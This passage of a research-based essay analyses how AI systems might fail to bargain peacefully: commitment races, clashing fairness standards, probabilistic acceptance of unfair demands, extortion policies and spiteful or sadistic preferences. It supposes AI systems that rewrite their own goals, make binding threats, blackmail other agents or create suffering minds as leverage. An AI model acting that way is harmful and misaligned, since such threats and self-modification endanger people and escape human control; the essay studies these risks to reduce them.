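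The last of his causes affects how bad a war gets as well as whether it starts. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets 0. So each side will hold back only if it expects the other to, and the boundaries create that expectation. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, which leaves fewer boundaries that apply to both sides. Even rules about the treatment of prisoners might be hard to agree on. The difficulty of limiting a war could matter more for suffering than the probability of war.

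Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more similar to humans, and giving them a place in democratic institutions or even giving them physical territory. Capping growth addresses the power shift most directly, but once an AI is strong enough to bargain over the cap, the cap has the same problem as the off-switch, so humans would do better to impose it before then.

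## How can commitments made in advance collide?

In the dispute over 100, A and B each expect 30 from fighting, so B does better to accept any share above 30. Suppose A makes itself unable to accept less than 69, and B learns of this before making a demand. B can take 31 or fight and expect 30, so it takes 31. A gets 19 more than it would from an even split, because it gave up its freedom to compromise. The economist Thomas Schelling popularised this idea in the 1950s, as Tatur notes in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. Union leaders use the tactic when they publicly promise their members a certain wage. If they would lose their jobs by accepting less, the employer knows that they won't back down.

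The tactic works only if B can still give way. If B has also bound itself to demand 69, neither can back down, and they fight over a prize they could have shared.

### When both sides bind themselves

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who try to commit to a demand, where only the bargainer knows how much it would lose by backing down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that such bargainers can fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if a large loss from backing down is unlikely.

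This is surprising, because weak commitments seem safer. A simplified version shows why both sides take the risk. Suppose a war would leave A and B with 10 each, and each can try to bind itself to demanding 70. Each attempt succeeds with probability k. If neither side is bound, they get 50 each. If only one is bound, the other gives in and takes 30. If both are bound, they fight.

A failed attempt changes nothing, so A only has to consider what happens if its attempt works. Suppose B is trying too. If B's attempt fails, A gets 70 instead of 50. If B's attempt works, A gets 10 instead of 30. A gains 20 in the first case and loses 20 in the second, so it should try whenever B's attempt is more likely to fail than to work. If B isn't trying, A gains whenever its own attempt works. So when k is below one half, both try, and they fight with probability k², which is 1% if k is 10% and 16% if k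 is 40%.

The risk disappears as k approaches zero. This fits Tatur's finding that when both sides' power to commit becomes very weak, all equilibria approach the same compromise, the generalised Nash bargaining solution, which maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains. When k is above one half, an agent that knows the other has tried to commit does better not to try itself, so each side wants to try first.

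Agents whose commitments always hold can also collide if neither knows what the other will demand. Suppose war is again worth 30 to each, and A believes that B will commit to demanding either 30 or 50. If A demands 50, it gets 50 in both cases. If A demands 70, it gets 70 when B demands 30, but when B demands 50 they go to war, which is worth 30 to A. If A thinks B will demand 30 with probability r, demanding 70 is worth 70r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 40r on average, which is more than 50 whenever r is above one half.

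If A thinks B is 60% likely to demand 30, demanding 70 has an expected value of 54 for A and is the better choice. If B thinks the same about A, both calculate correctly but misjudge each other, so they both demand 70 and fight.

Allowing for the chance that B would also demand 70 would not have changed A's choice between 50 and 70, because both lead to a fight if B demands 70. A could avoid that fight only by demanding 30, which is no better than fighting. If war were worth only 10, though, demanding 30 would become more attractive as insurance.

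### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that the advantage of committing first could push AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they will threaten somebody who is likely to give in, but will give in to a credible threat themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

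His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Being first in this sense depends on how much an agent knows about the others when it commits, not on the clock. If B commits on Monday and A commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, B's commitment has had no influence on A. An agent that learns more before committing will usually decide more wisely, but it may also learn of a commitment that it then has to give way to. Kokotajlo therefore thinks agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but that each has its own reason to stop learning early.

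One objection is that a highly capable AI would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI faces the pressure early, when it may not yet understand the problem. An AI could be wiser than people in most ways and still make a mistake nobody anticipated.

Another objection is that AI systems may rarely carry out devastating threats, since people rarely do. Kokotajlo points out that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. It might also be able to prove this more easily, be harder to retaliate against, and have less reason to care about its reputation. Besides, people do fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

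A third objection is that any AI foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before it's too late" would also accept many other bad arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but does not want to rely on it.

He does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is big. His case consists of a few anecdotes and reasoning about idealised agents. In one anecdote, a friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she could not bind herself to the threat.

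### Waiting, looking and conditional commitments

Why doesn't B find out what A has committed to before making its own demand? *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers AI systems that bargain through programs, which are procedures that set an agent's demands partly based on information about the other agent's procedure. The paper assumes that the AI systems can make fully credible commitments and have solved the problem of private information.

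Suppose B can read A's program on a trusted server. B could then choose a compatible demand and avoid a fight. But A can foresee this and add a clause that raises its demand if B looked before committing. This makes sense for A because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt to what it sees. Looking therefore makes B safer but probably gets it a worse deal, so B may prefer to commit without looking if it is willing to risk a fight.

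B could instead make a conditional commitment, such as a program that demands 60 but drops to 40 if the two demands clash. This has the same problem, because A can demand 60 from any program with such a clause and be sure of getting it. A fallback avoids rewarding greed if it takes effect only when A would have made the same demand even if B had no fallback. Some *safe Pareto improvements* (changes to bargaining that leave every party better off) use this idea.

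Some people hope that very capable agents will reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. An agent that chooses a fair demand can then expect the other to do the same. DiGiovanni doubts that their reasoning will be similar enough. Two agents could accept the same general theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the dispute, which evidence they notice, and how they simplify calculations too long to do in full.

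Another proposal is to make agents *updateless*. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have wanted to adopt before it learned anything that weakens its bargaining position. It doesn't have to rush to commit, because it can work out later what it should have committed to. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this could prevent rash commitments, such as those of an agent that had never considered another standard of fairness. But if two updateless agents each ignore the other's demands, they are again playing a game of Chicken in which both choose at once.

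In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an agent can delay only part of its commitment, setting a few constraints early, such as a minimum share, and leaving the rest until it has learned more. It can also refuse to receive news of the other side's commitments until it can make its own. This shows the other side that it cannot gain by committing first, but it is risky because both sides may refuse news and then commit to incompatible demands.

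A compulsory waiting period might help. No commitment would bind until all the agents had seen each other's commitments and had a chance to withdraw their own. But if the demands clashed, each side would want the other to withdraw, so the same contest could happen at the end of the waiting period instead. The wait would still give agents who had clashed by accident a chance to notice.

In the 2023 piece, DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He also expects extreme demands to be unusual, because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand. He claims only that the proposed solutions do not guarantee peace.

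### Sincere disagreement about fairness

Agents who want only what is fair can collide too, not just those trying to get more than an even share. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

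The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair bargain, and they can differ quite a lot. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use all of them, B has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The (unweighted) Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly get, so A receives about 67 and B about 33. If A accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B accepts the Nash standard, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50, and each thinks the other is a bully even though neither is trying to cheat.

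*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) also uses the example of the two friends and the two concerts to show when this can happen. If both friends go to Bach, one gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts, they get nothing. Three impartial principles lead to three different choices here. Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

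If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a coin toss would give each friend 2.5 on average and would be the right choice by every impartial standard. So sincere disputes about fairness arise mainly when the two sides' situations aren't symmetrical.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with simple learning agents in four small games. They paired each agent with either its training partner or an agent from a separate training run. In two of the games there was only one obvious way to cooperate, and agents from separate runs usually managed it. In the other two, where the players were in unequal positions, agents from separate runs did slightly worse together if they followed the same standard of fairness and much worse if they followed different ones. One training method didn't specify a standard, but its agents still settled on different outcomes in different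 runs of the concert game and failed to cooperate when paired across runs.

In another of the unequal games, the players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to work together to collect some of the coins, and these benefited one player more than the other. An egalitarian standard would let the disadvantaged player occasionally take an extra coin alone. But agents that the researchers had built to punish cheating sometimes mistook behaviour that followed an impartial standard for cheating and punished it, as in Kokotajlo's war but on a smaller scale.

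The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable standards instead of one. If the partner seemed to be following another standard on the list, the agent picked again at random from its list. It punished the partner only if it detected real cheating. This helped a lot, even when only one of the two agents was flexible. In the concert game, coordination broke down only when the two lists had nothing in common.

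But other agents can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either the larger total or the more equal outcome will always end up with the more equal one against a partner that accepts nothing else. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out standards that don't favour them, and if they all do this, their agents may no longer have any standard in common. An agent could instead refuse to switch standards but not punish a partner for an honest disagreement about which one to use, which would give up much less bargaining power.

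These were toy games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the lists by hand. They show that separately trained agents can fail in this way, but we can infer little from them about how often future systems would.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Suppose A thinks that 50 is fair and B demands 60. If A always accepts, everyone has a reason to demand 60 from it. If A always refuses, it will fight every agent that honestly disagrees about what is fair. A can instead accept with a probability just low enough that B gains nothing by demanding 60. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this policy in his serial novel *Planecrash*, and *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) explains it.

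If conflict is worth 30 to B and A accepts with probability p, demanding 60 is worth 60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p to B. This is less than the fair share of 50 as long as p is below 2/3. In general, if B demands D, the fair share is F and conflict is worth w to B, then p has to be below (F − w)/(D − w) to make the demand worth less to B than the fair share. A should therefore accept larger demands with lower probability. For example, A should accept a demand of 70 less than half the time.

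The limit depends heavily on how much B would mind a fight. These are the results for a demand of 60:

| What a fight is worth to B | Highest chance of accepting | How often they fight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 67% | 33% |
| 0 | 83% | 17% |
| −940 | 99% | 1% |

In every row, B loses an average of 10 from fighting, exactly the amount by which its demand exceeded the fair share. So the worse a fight would be for B, the less often the rule leads to one. The formula doesn't include harm to anyone else. If a fight would cause vast suffering but B is indifferent to suffering, the rule could still require A to risk that fight a third of the time.

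The rule also lowers A's expected payoff. With p at about 2/3, A gets 40 × 2/3 + 30 × 1/3, or about 37, which is more than the 30 it would get by always refusing but less than the 40 it would get by always accepting. A makes up this loss only if the rule discourages other unfair demands. If B sincerely believes that 60 is fair and never changes its mind, A takes the same expected loss each time they meet.

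An older version avoids the gamble. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. In our example, A could agree to take 39 while B takes 49, leaving 12 unused. B still gains nothing by demanding too much, and A does better than it would under the lottery. Part of the prize is wasted, but nobody fights, which is far better for anyone worried about suffering.

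The waste has to hurt B at least a little. A commenter called Stuart suggested that each side should get what the other considers fair, which here would be 40 for A and 50 for B. But then B would get 50 whatever it claimed, and could reduce A's share without reducing its own by claiming to have a different idea of fairness.

Yudkowsky imagines each side working toward such a deal by preparing a series of offers, each less fair to itself and worse for the other side than the last, until the two series meet. DiGiovanni's 2023 piece explains why B might refuse to take part. Suppose B is confident that A will back down without the procedure. If B joins, A knows that the worst outcome is no longer possible and may demand more. A could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if B had refused, which is hard to do.

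The lottery has practical problems too. A needs to know what a fight is worth to B, and Samin advises A to refuse outright if A knows nothing about this. B also has to believe that A will follow the dice. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of a similar approach at work. The then head of a risk analytics team at a financial technology company gave their boss a schedule of how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. They got an average rating, which meant a 90% chance of staying. They rolled a ten-sided die and stayed, but the boss never saw the roll.

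Repeated offers are another weakness. Suppose B proposes splitting ten dollars 9–1 in its own favor, and A accepts half the time but will still accept 5–5 after refusing. As Samin points out in the comments, B can then offer 9–1 first and 5–5 if A refuses, which gives B $7 on average. A can prevent this by refusing to consider any later offer, but it would then miss deals when B had a legitimate reason to improve its offer.

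If B commits to demanding 60 before it hears about A's rule, Samin says that A should still apply the rule, because otherwise it would reward agents for committing early. DiGiovanni objects that the rule deters B only if B chooses its demand in response to the rule. A doesn't let its own policy depend on B's because it doesn't want to be exploited, and B may reason the same way. If B believes that most agents give in to an unconditional demand, it may make one without checking what A would do. The rule then doesn't prevent B's demand, and the two sides still fight a third of the time.

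### Should we assume equilibrium?

Much bargaining theory assumes that rational agents will end up in equilibrium. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that this is a poor way to predict how capable AI systems would bargain. Agents in equilibrium have to anticipate each other's strategies correctly. But an agent can have good reason not to find out what the other will do before it commits, because if it learned enough for the equilibrium prediction to make sense, it might end up in an equilibrium that was worse for it.

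In the earlier example, A and B both demanded 70 because each thought the other would probably demand 30. Assuming that they predicted each other correctly would rule out the beliefs that led to the fight.

The assumption has several defences. Agents might learn to predict each other from experience, and some formal results suggest that rational learning leads to equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with much higher stakes, especially when everyone has been revising their beliefs in the meantime. Rational agents might also predict others by asking what they would do themselves, but he thinks this would work only among agents that reason in very similar ways. He also notes that people routinely depart from equilibrium even in fairly simple games.

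He would instead treat the other agent as one more uncertain part of the world. We should ask what beliefs A could plausibly hold about B, where those beliefs would come from, and which commitment A would then expect to turn out best. He considers Fearon's account of war, with its trade-offs under uncertainty, a good example of this method.

DiGiovanni also wants researchers to be more careful with phrases such as "B doesn't want to be exploited" or "B acts as if it moves first". Whether B would lose anything by considering an offer conditional on A's commitments depends on how B expects A to respond, which the second phrase doesn't specify. Yet someone who takes that phrase literally might conclude that B will ignore any such offer, even one of a safe Pareto improvement.

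His criticism is a persuasive warning against assuming that clever agents will coordinate. It isn't evidence that collisions are common, and Crawford's result shows that they can happen even in equilibrium. Dropping the assumption that agents will coordinate also makes prediction harder, since many different demands are reasonable under some set of beliefs. DiGiovanni admits that the work is hard and hopes only for rough conclusions. His model leaves out reputation, disputes among more than two agents, and developers' choices about how their systems behave.

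Those choices could matter a great deal because they affect what AI systems expect of each other. If developers trained their systems to make even-handed demands, and the systems knew this about each other, A would have good reason to think B was more likely to demand 50 than 30, so A would do better by demanding 50 too.

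## Does refusing to give in to threats reduce the harm?

A reputation for never giving in is the natural defence against threats, because it leaves nobody a reason to make them. How well this works depends on who makes the threat and what they know. It also requires both sides to agree on what counts as a threat.

### Extortion and deterrence

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats blackmail and deterrence as a single art of coercion. In its model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. The model fits both a kidnapper who demands a ransom and a government that threatens to retaliate if its neighbour invades. Hardly anyone wants an invader to ignore the government's threat, so a policy of refusing to give in to threats needs a way to distinguish blackmail from deterrence.

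Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, divides threats by purpose into deterrence (keeping someone from acting) and compellence (making someone act). This distinction only partly helps to identify extortion. A gangster who threatens a witness to keep her from testifying is deterring her, but most people would still call it extortion.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion by comparison with a default outcome. In extortion, A threatens to make B worse off than B would have been by default unless B hands something over. In trade, both sides do better than the default. Retaliation hurts both sides, but only in response to something uncooperative or harmful. The essay suggests that A's default might be whatever A would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests, but admits that this idea is vague.

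Suppose A has let B use its harbour for years and now demands a fee. The demand is an offer of trade if A would otherwise have closed the harbour to save money, but extortion if A would have left it open and threatens to close it only to get the fee. B can't easily tell which is true. B may also think that long use has given it a right to the harbour, in which case A's motives don't matter.

Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. An egoist would walk past by default, so on this definition the law extorts help from him. Most people still have reason to support it. The essay concludes that people accept or condemn these practices mainly by whether they benefit the average person. Extortion leaves most agents worse off, while the possibility of retaliation can keep them cooperating.

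AI systems would have the same difficulty. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that rewrites its own goals so that it strongly disvalues giving in to blackmail. It would then have to distinguish blackmail from an opponent who insists on $80 out of $100, an opponent who asks for $50, and a barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95.

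Agents who refuse to give in to extortion can end up fighting if they misjudge what counts as extortion. If A and B each believe the resource worth 100 is already theirs, each will see the other's demand as extortion. If neither ever gives in to extortion, they will fight, just as they would if both had committed to demanding 69.

### Why threaten suffering?

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion works well only if the threatener has much more to gain than to lose and carrying out the threat would hurt the target far more than the threatener. The target must also lose much less by giving in than it would if the threatener carried out the threat.

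A threat to create minds in pain can meet all these conditions if the target cares about suffering and the threatener doesn't. The threatener would use some computing power and energy, while the target might consider the result worse than losing everything it owns. If the target cares about suffering wherever it happens, guarding its own territory wouldn't help.

Other agents may also care about suffering, which could discourage the threat because they might join in retaliating. When many agents care about suffering, one act can also threaten them all at once. Each would prefer that someone else give in, and none wants to give in and have the threat carried out anyway because the others refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this makes giving in less attractive, and so makes the threat less likely to succeed.

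A target with unusual values has fewer allies. If only the target, B, cares about some kind of digital mind, other agents may not object when A threatens to torture those minds. They might still object if they disapprove of extortion in general. But they may not object to threats made in retaliation, as they would if they objected to the suffering itself.

### Always, never or sometimes

Suppose A threatens B with a harm that B considers as bad as losing 45. If B yields, A takes 20 from B. If B refuses, A carries out the threat and loses 5 by doing so. If B yields with probability y, A's expected gain from making the threat is 20y − 5(1 − y) = 25y − 5, which is positive only if y is above 20%.

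| Chance that B yields | A's average result if it threatens | Does A threaten? | Average harm A inflicts | B's average loss, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 19% | −0.25 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 21% | 0.25 | Yes | 35.6 | 39.8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | Yes | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 20 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

The harm is greatest when B yields just over 20% of the time, because A still gains on average from threatening and B refuses nearly four times out of five. The numbers are invented. The example also assumes that A knows how often B yields, always carries out its threat when B refuses, loses nothing by merely making a threat, and has no reputation to consider. It further assumes that B can't retaliate and that the demand and the harm from each threat carried out are fixed.

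If threateners can't tell who will yield, the same calculation applies to a whole population of targets. If 60% of them always yield and the rest never do, the average harm per target is 18. If a campaign against giving in cuts the share of yielders to 25%, the harm rises to about 34, and all of it falls on those who refuse. The threats stop only when the share drops below 20%.

A country's refusal to pay ransoms may do little to protect its citizens if other countries pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers terrorists who demand $1 million for an American journalist. Paying would strengthen the group and encourage others, so the US might be right to refuse even if it values her life at far more than $1 million. According to the essay, all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay, but only the US and the UK have stuck to it. Kidnappers who don't know where a foreigner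 comes from may therefore seize Americans in the hope that the victim's government will pay.

In the table, A never carries out a threat if B always yields, which could make yielding attractive to someone who wanted only to prevent suffering. But each time B yields, the threatener gets stronger and others learn that B is an easy target. If several of them make demands that B can't meet all at once, some may carry out their threats. According to the essay, such "threat auctions" probably wouldn't work very well, because a target facing many threats has more reason to refuse them all.

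**Yielding sometimes**, a little less than 20% of the time, looks better than never yielding. It deters A equally well, and if A makes the threat anyway, B sometimes avoids the harm. This is the randomised policy for unfair demands applied to threats, and B needs the same knowledge of A to use it. If A loses only 4 by carrying out the threat, A breaks even when B yields 4/24 of the time, or about 17%. If B yields 19% of the time, A therefore makes the threat, and B refuses 81% of the time.

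If a threatener loses little by carrying out a threat, even rare yielding can make threats worthwhile. If carrying one out lowers A's payoff by only 0.1, A breaks even when the target yields about 0.5% of the time. An agent indifferent to suffering might lose that little by creating it, so for threats that could cause an s-risk, yielding rarely enough to deter them may be almost the same in practice as never yielding.

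B can also try to raise the break-even point. It could hold its wealth in forms that A can't use, such as knowledge, or pretend to comply and then sabotage what A wanted. If this halves A's gain to 10, the break-even point rises from 20% to 33%.

A counterthreat raises A's costs instead. In an example from the essay, Alice can destroy all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. She breaks even if Bob yields a third of the time. If Bob is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, she needs him to yield 71% of the time to break even. But if she carries out her threat anyway, they lose $13,500 between them instead of $10,500.

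### Is it rational to refuse?

Once A has bound itself and made the threat, B loses 20 by yielding and 45 by refusing. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose effects will be best, so B should yield if it believes the threat. But if A follows the same theory, its threat is hard to believe unless it has bound itself, because it would have no reason to lose 5 by punishing B afterwards. As Ellsberg puts it, threats have a built-in implausibility because carrying them out harms the threatener too. Threateners get around this by binding themselves irrevocably or by putting up something that they would forfeit if they backed down. They can also appear irrational, or keep the victim unsure of what it would be rational for them to do.

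Under other decision theories, B should also consider why A made the threat. If A can predict B's response and threatens only agents it expects to yield, it will seldom threaten a B that would refuse. Timeless and evidential decision theory can therefore favour refusing, because they take such links between A's choice and B's into account. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, might even disregard evidence that a threat is credible.

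This argument depends on how well A predicts. Suppose A is right about B with probability q, and makes the threat only if it expects B to yield. An agent that always refuses gets threatened only when A is wrong, so it loses 45(1 − q) on average. An agent that always yields loses 20q. Refusing is better for B if q is above 45/65, or about 69%. But if the harm is 4,500 instead of 45, q has to be above 99.6%. The worse the threat, the more B has to trust A's judgment of it. (This counts only one encounter. If yielding attracts further threats, B has more reason to refuse.)

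Even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that A will back off. A could commit itself to carrying out the threat, and B could foresee this and give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for agents that can read each other's source code. It also mentions an argument that being the worse predictor can be an advantage. If B can read A but A can't read B, A can commit itself and be sure that B will notice.

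### When refusal does not deter

B's policy can deter A only if A knows about it, believes it and responds to it. An announcement alone doesn't prove that B will follow the policy, but a public promise is more convincing if B would lose credibility by breaking it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could change its own goals, which would deter blackmailers only if they could observe the change.

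*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) points out that a target's commitment never to give in harms the threatener, whereas a surrogate goal (an added goal that diverts threats) does not. The threatener may therefore commit to carrying out its threat without looking at the target's policy, and the target's refusal then comes too late to prevent the threat.

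Some threateners misjudge their targets, and others don't care what they would lose by carrying out a threat. Ellsberg notes that some threateners only pretend to be irrational but that Hitler really was. If B refuses to give in to such an opponent, it suffers the full harm and gains nothing, except perhaps a reputation that deters other threateners.

Refusal also fails if A wants to cause harm for its own sake. Suppose A would gain 2 by hurting B but would rather have 20, so it offers to leave B alone in exchange for 20. If B refuses, A hurts B, so yielding would have prevented the harm. Oddly, because hurting B is now A's default, giving A the 20 counts as trade by the definition above. But if B regularly gave in to agents like this, others would have a reason to become cruel or to seem so. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI might change its goals to become a better blackmailer.

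### Bargaining rules that resist threats

In classical bargaining theory, threats affect what each side gets even if nobody carries them out. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier bargaining theory to include threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two then bargain with those threats as the fallback.

If A and B can pay each other and value money equally, they divide the gains from agreement equally. Suppose carrying out A's threat would leave A worse off by 5 and B by 45. Agreeing avoids a total loss of 50, so each gains 25 compared with the threat being carried out. A ends up with 25 − 5 = 20 and B with 25 − 45 = −20, which means B pays A 20, as in the earlier example.

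In this case A gets half the difference between the harm to B and the cost to itself, so a harm of 445 at the same cost would be worth 220 to A. A therefore gains by finding worse things to do to B. Nobody carries out a threat as long as both sides reach the agreement that the theory predicts. But if they fail to agree for a reason outside the model, such as a misunderstanding, A carries out the worst threat it has found.

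The theory also needs some way to hold players to their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce develop a suggestion by Nash about which equilibrium to expect, and extend the reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's one-off setting.

Later work has looked for rules that reward threats less. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from a generalisation of Nash's approach in which each coalition tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponents' payoff, which again gives it a reason to hurt them. An alternative, the ROSE value, removes much of this incentive. In the simplest case, where A can act and B can only pay, B compensates A only for what A gives up by cooperating.

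Suppose A runs a factory that earns it 10 and pollutes B's land, costing B 45. Under the ROSE rule, B pays A 10, or a penny more, to close it. If A instead threatens to poison the land purely for leverage, at a cost of 5 to itself, B pays nothing, because A gives up nothing by stopping. Under Nash's approach, A would get 27.5 for closing the factory and 20 for dropping the threat. An agent that gains 2 from cruelty still gets paid under the ROSE rule, but only 2.

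The ROSE rule protects only partly against threats. When both sides can act, A may be able to spoil each of B's options except the one A wants. A can still gain from doing this, but its gain is limited by how much it wants that option, no matter how badly it could hurt B.

Ray and Vohra (2024) reduce the influence of a different kind of threat, in which a group threatens to leave and do better on its own. Their solution requires the agreement to give the group at least what it could get by leaving, but the threat doesn't otherwise raise the group's share. Suppose three equal agents share 90, so that each would normally get 30. If two of them could secure 50 by leaving, their shares wouldn't change, because they already get 60 together. If they could secure 70, their combined share would have to rise to 70.

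*Cooperative Oracles* gives each agent a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. An agent could then refuse bad deals without defining a threat, but it would have to define fairness, and agents can disagree about that too. None of these rules restrains an agent that rejects them, so B would still need a policy for refusing.

### Agents that never make threats

Threats would cause no harm if agents didn't make them. In the example, the two sides lose 50 in total when B refuses a threat, while giving in only moves 20 from B to A. An agent equally likely to be A or B would therefore gain nothing on average from threats that succeed, and would lose on average from those that are carried out.

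*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how this could persuade even an agent that can now make threats. If it thinks that others reason as it does, it may conclude that making threats makes others more likely to threaten it. An updateless agent might ask what it would have chosen before it knew which position it would be in. Both arguments depend on a strong correlation between the agents' decisions. An agent with no reason to believe in such a correlation could accept the arithmetic and still make the threat.

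Self-interest sometimes also gives agents a reason not to make threats. An agent that makes threats can lose trading partners. According to the essay, threats probably hurt the threatener's reputation in most cases, but this is far from certain, since mafia members can gain respect by carrying them out.

Whether agents that refuse to make threats can compete with those that make them depends on how often targets give in. If B yields 60% of the time, A gains 10 on average from each threat, so agents that refuse to make threats fall behind. If B yields only 10% of the time, A loses 2.5 on average from each threat, so agents that make threats fall behind.

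Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many AI systems have the same technology, compete for scarce resources and fail to coordinate. Any system slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. They argue that the survivors would replace nearly all their original goals with ones that influence other agents in their favour. This could make systems better at blackmail or harder to blackmail. Even if threats stopped benefiting the agents who made them, agents might later start making them again. Once nobody makes threats, an agent that would yield does as well as one that would refuse, so agents that would yield could become more common until threats were worthwhile again.

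Most agents would therefore benefit from joint measures against extortion, such as agreeing to punish anyone who attempts it. But each can leave the work to others, and an agent confident that it will make threats but never receive them has no reason to help. AI systems could also agree to limit how far they change their goals. Miller and colleagues think this agreement would be easier to keep because changing goals influences only those who can observe the change, so an AI that cheats usually has to reveal it to somebody. But the AI might reveal it to only one other agent, which could be enough for blackmail because a blackmailer may need to convince only its victim.

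## Which preferences make conflict likelier or crueller?

In most of the examples so far, A and B cared only about what they would get. Real agents may also care about what their opponent gets, how they rank, or how much they stand to win in a gamble. Clifton calls preferences *conflict-prone* if they shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting. In the extreme case, the agent sees no downside to fighting, so there is nothing to bargain about. He thinks such extremes are quite unlikely. Milder versions matter because a narrower bargaining range makes it easier for private information, doubtful promises or incompatible commitments to cause a fight.

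### Eight preferences

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. An agent with *generalised spite* wants to frustrate everyone else's preferences. A *vengeful* agent targets those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with *spite towards a group* targets anyone associated with that group, whatever they have done.

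Spite can look like punishment, but the motive differs. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, so they seemed to be punishing the theft. Capuchin monkeys did it whenever the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner got it, which seems spiteful.

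A *sadistic* agent wants its victim to be in pain, whereas a spiteful one might be content to destroy B's property. But the sadist may not care whether the victim is B, and could build a mind just to hurt it.

An *unforgiving* agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they will act as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

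The remaining three don't involve any wish to harm. An agent with a *taste for risk* prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. An agent with a strong *concern for status* will give up a lot, and make others lose a lot, to protect its rank. *Having little to lose* depends partly on the agent's circumstances and partly on what it values.

| Preference | Does it make conflict more frequent? | Does it make conflict more cruel? |
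|---|---|---|
| Generalised spite | Usually, with any opponent | Yes |
| Vengefulness | Yes, once there is a grievance, though fear of revenge may prevent some conflicts | Yes |
| Spite towards a group | Yes, between groups | Yes, even towards people who did nothing |
| Sadism | Somewhat, if fighting provides victims | Yes |
| Unforgivingness | Yes, when demands clash | Yes, because the punishment has no end |
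| Taste for risk | Yes | Not directly, though it can raise the stakes |
| Concern for status | Yes | Only if humiliating others raises one's rank |
| Having little to lose | Yes | Somewhat, because retaliation is no restraint |

These answers follow from the definitions, and nobody has measured the effects in powerful agents. Sadism is unusual because peace doesn't prevent the harm. If A and B divided the resource equally, a sadistic A could still use its half to create minds in pain.

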